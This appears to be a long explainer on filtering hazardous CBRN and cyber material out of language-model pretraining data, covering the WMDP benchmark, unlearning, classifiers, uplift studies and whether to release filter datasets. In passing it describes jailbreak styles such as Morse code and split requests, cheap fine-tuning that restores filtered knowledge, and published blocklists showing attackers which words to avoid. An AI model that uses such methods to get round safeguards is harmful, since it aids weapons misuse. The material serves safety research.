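# Filtering pretraining data to prevent hazardous capabilities

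## What filtering hazardous pretraining data means

Filtering hazardous pretraining data means removing documents about weapons and cyberattacks from the text an AI model learns from, before training starts. Developers do it so that the model never learns the material it would need to help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or attack a computer network. Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and try to keep it out of the model's responses. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers have also tried filtering the data for models trained on protein and DNA sequences.

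### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building one. The developer runs a huge corpus, mostly from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. The developer doesn't choose the subjects one by one, so anything that helps predict the text can end up in the weights, including French grammar, baseball statistics and the molecular biology of influenza. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes pretraining as using billions or trillions of examples and occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A developer who finds a dangerous document in the corpus afterwards is therefore unlikely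 to start again.

Models also forget facts as pretraining continues, and *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that this forgetting follows a power law, fast at first and then slower. A fact that the corpus mentions once will mostly fade, but the documents a filter misses may still matter, because models can learn a good deal from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its training documents were in English, with a few scattered words of French, yet researchers could still get some basic French out of it.

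After pretraining, many developers run a shorter stage on better or more specialised text, which they call mid-training or annealing. Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes general text with code, mathematics or text in the form of instructions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several such phases in a row. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The smaller stage still needs filtering, because developers who want a model to be good at science add more scientific text at this point.

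In post-training, the last stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on sample answers and rewards it for good responses, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests. The datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. Rathi and Radford hold that the model acquires capabilities more or less indiscriminately in pretraining and that post-training makes them usable. If they are right, most of the hazardous capability comes from pretraining. Developers can still filter post-training data, and one good reason to do so is that they often train a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A teacher that learned from an unfiltered corpus could pass on hazardous knowledge that the student's own corpus lacked.

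The simplest filter deletes whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens, either by letting the model read a hazardous passage without learning to predict it or by blanking the passage out. Both kinds of filtering differ from the "content filters" that a company runs on a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs. The phrase "safety filtering" in a developer's documentation can also mean something else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, uses it for filtering personal data and sexual content, and describes filters for individual harms as future work.

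### Preventing knowledge and suppressing it

The usual safeguard for a model already trained on the virology literature is to train it to refuse dangerous questions. The knowledge stays in the weights, and people extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks put the request in Morse code or Swahili, and others split it into harmless-looking parts. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

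A company can also use separate classifiers to block dangerous questions to the model and dangerous answers from it. Bengio and colleagues rate these content filters as very effective against misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. Rathi and Radford say that jailbreaks that are easy to find defeat even these defences.

Unlearning goes further, since it changes the weights in order to remove a subject from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave an influential example. Their method trains the model on the sum of two penalties:

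L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first penalty is small when the model's internal activity on hazardous text resembles that of a novice in the subject. The second is small when its activity on ordinary text stays close to what it was before. The number α sets the weight of the second penalty. The method worked well on question-and-answer tests, but it has held up badly against people who can retrain the model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. One explanation, which they quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning tends to produce a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and more fine-tuning removes it.

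Filtering aims to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge in the first place. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a plain-language companion to the paper the non-profit lab co-wrote, explains that a would-be bomb-maker gets little out of a model that never learned how bombs work, even if it doesn't refuse to answer.

In 2024, Li and colleagues objected that users could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and that few people have any say over pretraining. By contrast, a company that serves a model from its own machines can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning can restore filtered knowledge, as advocates of filtering concede. EleutherAI claims only "tamper-resistance" and does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Advocates are betting that an attacker will need far more resources to teach a model a subject from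 scratch than to uncover knowledge it already has.

Filtering has a second limit, which removing more data would not fix. It can keep information out of the model's weights, but a user can still supply that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology quite well when the prompt included the relevant passage. They add that someone who can search for such a passage could also read it without the model's help, so the model may not add much. That seems right for a single fact, but less obviously so for a large set of papers that a novice could not follow.

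Some newer methods fall between prevention and suppression. One steers hazardous knowledge into a small part of the network during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this has an advantage over filtering, because a single training run can yield both a restricted model and a full one for trusted users. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the corpus and also trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the knowledge but trains the model to refuse unless a special marker appears, which only the company's servers can insert. That could suit a closed service, but it would do little for a model that people run themselves, because they can insert the marker too.

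### Why open-weight models depend on it most

Refusals, content filters and account bans work best when every request passes through the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own hardware, so their requests never reach those servers. A content filter is a separate program, so the user can leave it out. Refusals and unlearning are built into the weights, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning.

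The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, copies on other sites and private disks remain, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. While the operator of a closed service can patch a weakness after the first incident, an open-weight developer has to get the safeguard right before release, or before pretraining if the safeguard is a filter.

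This matters more as open models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, The Decoder reported in 2026. According to TechInformed, government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The closed American models in the same comparison ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the testers had to arrange specially because the public versions have them on. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

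The Singapore document rates careful selection of the training data as the "hardest to strip out after release" of the safeguards available today. The other safeguards are weak, so this ranking doesn't show how hard removal would be. Developers of closed models also have some reason to care, because thieves who stole the weights could try to remove safeguards just as someone who downloaded them could. However, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

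### The WMDP benchmark

To check whether a filter has worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge, but they cannot safely publish questions on how to build a weapon. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark instead. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to the published paper by Li and colleagues (a preprint gave 4,157). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

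WMDP's questions test proxy knowledge, meaning knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is general biology, which is harmless and which a model should keep. The top level is knowledge no model should have, such as a recipe for smallpox. The middle level is expert material such as reverse genetics, the techniques for reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence, and WMDP draws its questions from this level. One sample question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist would know the answer, and someone planning to cause harm might too. The hope is that a model without the middle level will also lack the top level.

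Some evidence supports that hope. While writing the benchmark, the team withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. It then tested two models on them, before and after unlearning, and each scored about the same as on the public questions. The public questions therefore seem to track more sensitive knowledge, at least when both are multiple choice. WMDP does not test laboratory skill, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They write that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help, but a high score does not make it dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

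Random guessing scores 25% on these tests, so results are best compared by their margin over chance. In the unlearning experiment, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. Its margin over chance fell from 40.5 points to 4.3, which means that about a tenth of the measurable knowledge was left. Guessing strategies can also inflate a score, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore used a reduced set of 868 questions, which excluded any that other models could answer from the options alone, and a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

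Even a clean score near 25% doesn't show whether knowledge is missing or hidden. Zephyr scored close to chance after unlearning, and so would a model that had never been trained on the material. The difference appears only when someone tries to restore the knowledge.

### From toxicity filters to weapons

Developers filtered pretraining data for other purposes long before anyone published tests of filtering out knowledge about weapons. Rathi and Radford cite research from 2019 onwards on filtering out toxic language, and later projects filtered out private information. By 2025 several large developers mentioned filtering for harmful content in the documents that accompany their models, but O'Brien and colleagues complained that none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or whether it had worked. EleutherAI's explanation is that pretraining experiments cost too much for most universities,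 and that companies keep quiet about their data for fear of competitors and copyright suits. The first detailed public experiments appeared in August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues reported filtering biology out of the training data of open-weight models, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a CBRN filter at Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to limit broad fields of knowledge better than it limits narrow behaviours, so the older work on toxicity is an uncertain guide to these results.

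Research since then has asked four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. The first is whether the filter finds the hazardous material in a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. The second is whether the model then lacks the capability or can reconstruct it from the remaining science. The third is whether the lack lasts after fine-tuning. On protein models, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable. The fourth is how much useful knowledge the model loses. The unlearned Zephyr kept nearly all of its score on a general exam but lost much of its introductory virology, and a filter also has to separate hazardous from useful material within that subject.

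## Deciding which content counts as hazardous

"Dangerous knowledge" is too vague a rule for a filter to apply. A microbiology textbook, a news report about a nerve-agent attack and a paper on how influenza spreads between animals all have some connection to weapons, and a developer has to decide how to treat each. Developers usually describe the attack they fear, list the kinds of text that would help someone carry it out, and then write instructions precise enough for a person or a program to apply to a single document.

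### From a feared attack to a list of topics

A threat model describes who the attacker is, which weapon they want and what they cannot yet do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on blocking dangerous chatbot conversations, considers a non-expert whom a language model might raise to an expert's level. The paper argues that the model helps such a person significantly only if it is reliable (a novice can't check the science), assists with the vast majority of their questions, and gives specific instructions instead of general knowledge. An experienced virologist would need far less, perhaps a few obscure results. A developer who worries mostly about novices therefore has reason to remove explanations and troubleshooting advice that an expert would find elementary.

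For the biology part of WMDP, Li and colleagues focused on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, such as influenza and smallpox, and added a little on anthrax, which is very lethal but does not spread from person to person. They then divided an attack into stages in which the attacker has an idea, designs the agent (for instance by finding its genetic sequence), builds it, tests it, learns from the test and tries again, and releases it. They derived six categories of knowledge from these stages.

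| Category | What it covers | Stage of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | Past programmes and attacks, with their strains and delivery systems | Idea, release |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent | Idea |
| Viral vector research | Viruses engineered to carry genes into cells | Idea |
| Reverse genetics and easy editing | Reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence | Building |
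| Expanding access | Niche techniques and loopholes that make pathogens easier to obtain | Building |
| Dual-use virology | Virology with both medical and harmful uses | Not specified |

Some of these choices are debatable. Doctors use viral vectors in gene therapy, yet the topic accounts for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in the preprint's count. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but believe that wide access to the information benefits the general public little and could do harm.

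The list's designers also left out areas of biology that they did not think they could safely name in a public benchmark, and they added nothing on releasing pandemic pathogens beyond the historical cases. A filter based on the list will have the same gaps. O'Brien and colleagues took the benchmark as their target and say they did not address where the boundary of hazardous content should lie. They also drew their blocklist from a collection that includes the papers behind the benchmark's questions. Their filter and their test therefore share one definition of hazard, so a low score can't show whether that definition is good.

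A more basic objection is that a lack of equipment and reagents, rather than of knowledge, may be what stops attackers. Li and colleagues give three answers. First, laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur "biohacker" labs may make materials easier to get. Second, some knowledge helps attackers get around the shortage, such as knowing the weak points in the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Third, knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. The first answer is a forecast, but the second identifies a kind of text that developers could reasonably prioritize for filtering.

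### From topics to a written standard

A topic list still leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. Anthropic addresses this with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. Chen and colleagues used one for their CBRN pretraining filter but did not publish it. They refer readers to Sharma and colleagues' example, which covers chemical weapons.

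That example starts from an existing list of chemicals, the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The rule forbids content on acquiring, producing, formulating (making into a usable preparation), weaponizing, or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical. It also forbids advice on evading export controls and suppliers' checks for chemicals on Schedule 1 or 2. Because the treaty lists the substances, the people applying the rule only have to decide whether a text deals with one of the forbidden activities.

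A second list gives examples of permitted content, such as the uses of common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues report that this list can improve the classifier considerably. It also has a column for harmful material outside chemistry, including how to make a gun, presumably so that the classifier learns not to flag dangers that other rules cover.

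Anthropic wrote this example for conversations, and it needs some changes before it can sort documents. It covers "any conversation" about the forbidden activities, but an encyclopedia article can mention that a country produced nerve agents without teaching anyone how. A rule for documents therefore needs to measure detail. Li and colleagues wrote such a rule to collect hacking texts for their unlearning experiments. They asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, whether each passage contained procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an attack, rather than just discussion of the subject. They kept passages that scored 9 or more. Such a high threshold is good for collecting clear examples, but a filter that used it would leave a lot of moderately detailed material in the corpus.

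O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, erred toward labeling documents hazardous. They told a language-model judge to label a document hazardous if it matched any item on a list, to count borderline texts as hazardous, and to lean toward the same label for technical writing about COVID. The published version of the instructions redacts the list, so outsiders can't see what it covered.

Even a carefully written rule may not fully define what counts as hazardous. Chen and colleagues tried two constitutions covering different aspects of CBRN. A large model prompted with the first did best at sorting synthetic test documents, but when they added it to their filter, the model they trained on the filtered data had slightly more CBRN knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the synthetic documents may have differed too much from real ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to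 specify in a simple prompt. A classifier trained on labelled examples worked better. If Chen and colleagues are right, the labelled examples are part of the definition, and anyone reviewing a developer's standard would need to see them as well as the rules.

### How wide to draw the line

A rule can forbid a whole topic or only particular steps within it. Whole topics are easier to recognise, and removing them leaves the model less material for working out what is missing. It also removes more useful science, though how much depends on the field. Li and colleagues think a model could lose the history of bioweapons programmes without much harm to its knowledge of medicine or general biology. They consider most cybersecurity knowledge useful to both attackers and defenders. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's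 general abilities. These judgements suggest forbidding whole topics in a few parts of biology and only particular steps in most other areas.

Developers also have to choose between removing the hazardous facts themselves and removing the proxy knowledge around them. WMDP's proxy questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it. For example, research on making known viruses more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model that lacks the first should lack much of the second. However, filtering proxy knowledge removes many harmless and useful papers to withhold a few hazardous conclusions.

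The last choice is whether to judge each document alone or by what it adds to the others. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues scored documents one at a time, which is the only way to process hundreds of millions of them with little compute. But the novice in the threat model needs help with nearly every step, and that help could be spread across fifty papers, none of them alarming alone. Filtering out a whole layer of proxy knowledge indirectly addresses this by removing many of the pieces at once. A more direct approach would be to estimate how much each training document contributes to a model's score on a hazard test and remove the largest contributors. Chen and colleagues propose this as future work, using a technique called influence functions.

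### If anyone can look it up

Pretraining corpora consist mostly of public text, so almost everything a filter removes is still available online. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions on building a pathogen mostly draw on knowledge a low-skilled person can find through routine online sources. Critics can reasonably ask what a developer gains by filtering out information that anyone can find in seconds with a search engine.

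One reply is that a model, unlike a document, gathers scattered material, explains it at the reader's level and helps when an experiment goes wrong. Advocates of filtering do not always acknowledge how much their case depends on this reply. O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk from passages supplied in the prompt because people could read them without the model, and the same reasoning applies to passages in the training data. Filtering is therefore worthwhile only if a model trained on a whole literature is much more useful than the literature itself.

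Another reply is that someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no queries to a search engine or an AI company, so the police have no record to find and no company can notice a pattern. This is plausible, but it applies only to models that run offline, and only where somebody could otherwise obtain and use the search records.

The first reply can be tested by comparing people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The difference in how well they do is the model's uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind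 and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using a harmless virus for tasks that model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which reagents or procedures to use.

Only four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The models did best on cell culture, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success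 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

The trial is only weak evidence that models have no effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against very large effects, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. The team warns against treating the result as a worst case, since users will become more skilled and newer tools make fewer errors.

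*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work done at a computer. Novices attempted difficult biology problems, with as much as 13 hours for some of them. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had worked without models on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The groups were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, and the tasks involved no lab work. Still, participants in the comparison group could search the web for as long as the task allowed, and they got most of the answers wrong. This is evidence against the claim that a model adds nothing when the information is already public.

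The two studies are compatible if models help people far more with reading and planning than with hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The use of video also weakens the argument about search trails. The people with models searched less than the others but still relied heavily on video sites, so an attacker like them would leave a record anyway. The argument applies better to someone who can already do the laboratory work and only needs written answers.

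Neither study included a filtered model, so the case for filtering still has a gap. In the laboratory, the models helped most clearly with cell culture, a routine skill that a well-aimed filter should leave alone. They often gave wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly, which is closer to the material a filter would target. A trial with a third group, using a filtered model, would show how much of the uplift comes from the text that filters remove. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The evidence so far gives little support for removing isolated facts that anyone can look up, and more for removing bodies of technical writing that a novice could find but not use.

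### A borderline case: a review of vaccine vectors

A hypothetical but typical review article on viral vectors for vaccines compares several carrier viruses, including the canarypox virus. It explains which kinds of cell each virus enters and sets their trial results beside those of an older inactivated vaccine. It contains no laboratory protocols. Under the threat model, it looks harmless because it would not noticeably help a novice obtain a pathogen that spreads.

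A rule based on WMDP's topics would nevertheless remove it, because viral vector research is one of the six categories. O'Brien and colleagues' cautious labelling rule would probably remove it too, since one match is enough and doubtful cases count as hazardous. Their keyword filter might delete it without further assessment. The stricter version deletes any document with two blocklist terms, and the published sample of those terms includes both "canarypox virus" and "inactivated vaccine". The milder version passes such documents to a classifier, which may still remove them. This version removed the abstract of a review on whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics, among other documents.

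A rule based on steps, such as the hacking standard adapted to biology, would keep the review because nobody could carry out a procedure from it. A biological version of Anthropic's constitution would cover acquiring, producing or delivering agents on a list of dangerous ones. It would also keep the review, since canarypox would not be on the list. A companion paper with a full protocol for growing the virus in quantity would be harder to classify, because the virus is harmless but some of the technique would work for other viruses.

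For a developer worried about novices, it makes sense to keep the review and have an expert look at the protocol. The written standard can achieve this by listing reviews of vaccine technology without protocols among its examples of permitted content. But a model trained on many such reviews will learn which vector enters which cells, and one of WMDP's sample questions tests this knowledge. The developer then has to accept a somewhat higher benchmark score or leave the vector questions out of the target.

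## Collecting and sharing labelled examples of hazardous text

To build a classifier, a developer needs documents already labelled hazardous or harmless. The classifier is trained on most of them, and the developer keeps the rest to measure its mistakes. Even a keyword filter needs such a collection, because its developer has to find words that are common in hazardous documents and rare elsewhere. But collecting the examples brings together material that was scattered across a whole literature, which would also help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used the same set of biology papers to train their filter and, later, to attack the models it was meant to protect.

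### Where the examples come from

That set is the WMDP biology "forget corpus", 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers used to write the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues paired it with a "retain corpus" of general biology, using keywords to exclude the hazardous topics. The forget corpus's labels reflect expertise only indirectly. It has more than a dozen papers for every biology question, so it seems unlikely that a specialist read each one and judged it dangerous. It also consists almost entirely of scientific papers, so a classifier trained on it may miss the same knowledge in the lecture transcripts, news stories and exam questions found in a web crawl.

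O'Brien and colleagues tried to fix this by having a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each hazardous paper three times, as lectures, exams or articles. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents that their keyword list had flagged. Original papers made up only 23% of the 67,517 hazardous examples in the final training set, while rewrites made up 68% and web documents about 10%. The classifier therefore learned to recognise hazardous web pages almost entirely from another model's labels, including the mistaken ones.

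For their work on unlearning cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass" and "firmware extraction", and kept the passages that a language model rated as detailed hacking instructions. They found harmless examples by searching for subjects such as databases and operating systems. A filter trained on these examples might learn only to distinguish security from other computing topics. The difficult decisions are between offensive and defensive texts about the same weakness, and the collection contains few defensive texts.

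A developer can also have a model write the examples. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their CBRN classifiers, so they gave WMDP questions to a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to refuse, and used its answers as the hazardous documents. For the harmless documents, they used Claude's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

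This method is quick, and each question already comes with a label. However, the documents are all answers to exam questions, written in one model's style, and they include any scientific errors the model makes. These weaknesses may explain why the classifier that scored best on the synthetic documents made a poor filter. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the text their filter flagged in the real corpus and found the flags correct, but that check can't reveal the documents a filter misses.

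### When the examples are classified

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because the people best able to label the examples can't disclose much of what they know. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests ran in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. Anthropic later explained that, after a year of testing, the agency gave it a list of risk indicators to help distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

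Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, but neither side could supply real examples to test it on, because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' data. Instead, Anthropic took sample prompts from the agency and generated more like them, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked them against the expected labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

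In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. For those figures to be consistent, about three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, so the result for harmless prompts is probably based on fewer than a hundred of them. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

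This classifier screens conversations with Claude, not training data. Developers could adapt the procedure to documents, with a government agency supplying indicators and checking the labels on invented examples. But a company that ran the agency's indicators over a web corpus would end up with a list of documents that match the government's signs of weapons development. That list would be sensitive even though the documents were already public.

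### Information hazards in a filter's parts

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his categories apply here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could work out in detail, and sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has a huge number of possible ways to do harm to search through, and singling out the most potent ones shortens that search.

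Labelled corpora are mainly an attention hazard, at least when they consist of published papers. They are also ready-made training data for someone who wants to restore what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more, so the bottleneck may be good data. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting such data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. They concede that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do. Still, if they are right, a developer who publishes a high-quality corpus undoes much of the protection the filter was supposed to provide.

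Li and colleagues chose proxy knowledge for WMDP with this danger in mind. Two additional experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export controls. These precautions make WMDP safer to share, but they also mean that a filter trained on its papers learns from few examples of the most dangerous material.

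Keyword lists vary more in how much they would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random 100 of their 6,178 terms, and entries like "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" would not help anyone choose a weapon. Chen and colleagues compiled names of CBRN-related things that they thought warranted extra caution, and a list like that would save an attacker more searching. Publishing any blocklist also lets someone who wants to get a document past the filter see which words to avoid.

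A trained classifier may be more dangerous to share than a keyword list, because an attacker could use it to collect the documents a developer would discard. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which is far less work than having experts read the literature. The attacker's collection would include many false alarms, and it could only be as good as the classifier's training examples. One of Chen and colleagues' experimental methods is riskier still, because the detector is itself a language model that specialises in the hazardous subject. They trained this "canary model" on harmful CBRN text and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

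*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that someone can undo a filter for under $80 of computing time, even on the largest model tested. Its ethics statement cites Bostrom and acknowledges that this conclusion could be an information hazard. In his terms it is mostly an idea hazard, though a mild one, since researchers had been warning for years that fine-tuning could restore filtered knowledge. The low cost is new information that might encourage attackers, but developers and governments also need it, because otherwise they might rely on a safeguard that is this cheap to remove.

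### Who released what

Research teams have made quite different decisions about these materials.

| Work | Made public | Withheld or restricted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Questions, code, cybersecurity search terms | 122 biology questions; biology forget corpus available on request | Sensitive information, for the questions |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Code, models, training mixes | "Dataset of filtered pretraining data" | Caution |
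| Chen and colleagues | Description of methods and results | Constitution, filter, data, models | None |
| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | Detailed methods and settings | Weights, filtered and withheld data, fine-tuning code | Recovery is cheap |
| Anthropic, with the NNSA | Outline of the process, test results | Risk indicators, test prompts | Classified information and user data |

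Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute worked with both O'Brien and colleagues and the protein researchers, yet the two teams made different choices about what to release. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that their models were weaker than other open models of similar size and that they had handled only proxy knowledge. They held back one dataset, presumably the documents their filter had removed, since they released the mixes they trained on. The protein researchers had shown that a safeguard fails, and their code and data would have made the failure easier to repeat. They withheld both but published the finding because it shows the need for other protections, such as controls on access to models and data.

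It isn't clear how much the withholding achieves. All the protein sequences come from public sources, and the paper gives the rules for excluding viruses, the training settings and the method of calculating costs. According to its reproducibility statement, this is everything needed to repeat the work. Withholding would therefore only delay a skilled attacker, though it might lead an unskilled one to give up. It makes more sense for a corpus that took experts months to assemble than for one that a program can rebuild from a public database.

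Some holders share their data only on request, a middle course between public release and secrecy. CAIS and SecureBio, two non-profits that helped create the WMDP benchmark, share its biology papers through a form titled *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. Applicants give their names, affiliations (or "N/A") and collaborators, and may not pass the papers on without permission. Those still waiting after 24 hours are told to email, and with so little time for review, the form probably does more to record who has the papers than to vet them. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, for a biology platform with restricted keywords and sequences, allows up to 30 days for review, which leaves time for a real check but may make honest researchers wait a month.

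### What secrecy costs

Outsiders have found mistakes in WMDP because its questions are public. According to the project's notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, one reader noticed a fault in how the cybersecurity answers were shuffled. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed out biology questions with too little potential for misuse, and the team removed them. O'Brien and colleagues later found that nearly a third of the biology questions could be answered from the options alone. Each of these faults would have distorted the measured effect of a filter, and the original team missed them all even though at least two experts had checked every question.

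Chen and colleagues did not have that kind of help, and they could not say whether the synthetic test documents or the written prompt caused their best-scoring classifier to fail on real text. A developer choosing a method would want to know, because the first problem requires better test documents and the second requires a different kind of classifier. A team outside the company could probably find out, but it would need the synthetic documents and a sample of the classifier's decisions.

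Kyle O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's study because a separate team had reached similar results. The agreement lends some support to both sets of results, since the two groups used different data and filters. But it isn't a replication. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its experiment, so a mistake in how Anthropic chose or labelled documents could go unnoticed.

Replication is also expensive when a team withholds its models. The contract that covered O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining cost $476,000. EleutherAI released 18 models, with up to 101 intermediate versions of some, which let other researchers try new attacks and measurements without that expense. The protein researchers trained each of their models only once, so some differences between model sizes may be due to chance, and anyone who wants to check has to pay for the pretraining again.

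Some checking is possible without releasing the dangerous examples. Li and colleagues kept their 122 sensitive questions private but ran models on them and published the scores, and the NNSA checked Anthropic's labels without revealing its secrets. A trusted institution could likewise keep a private collection of truly hazardous documents, run developers' classifiers on it and report how many documents each missed. Developers would still need their own training examples, and everyone outside the institution would have to trust its labels.

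## Building the filter with keywords, classifiers and language-model judges

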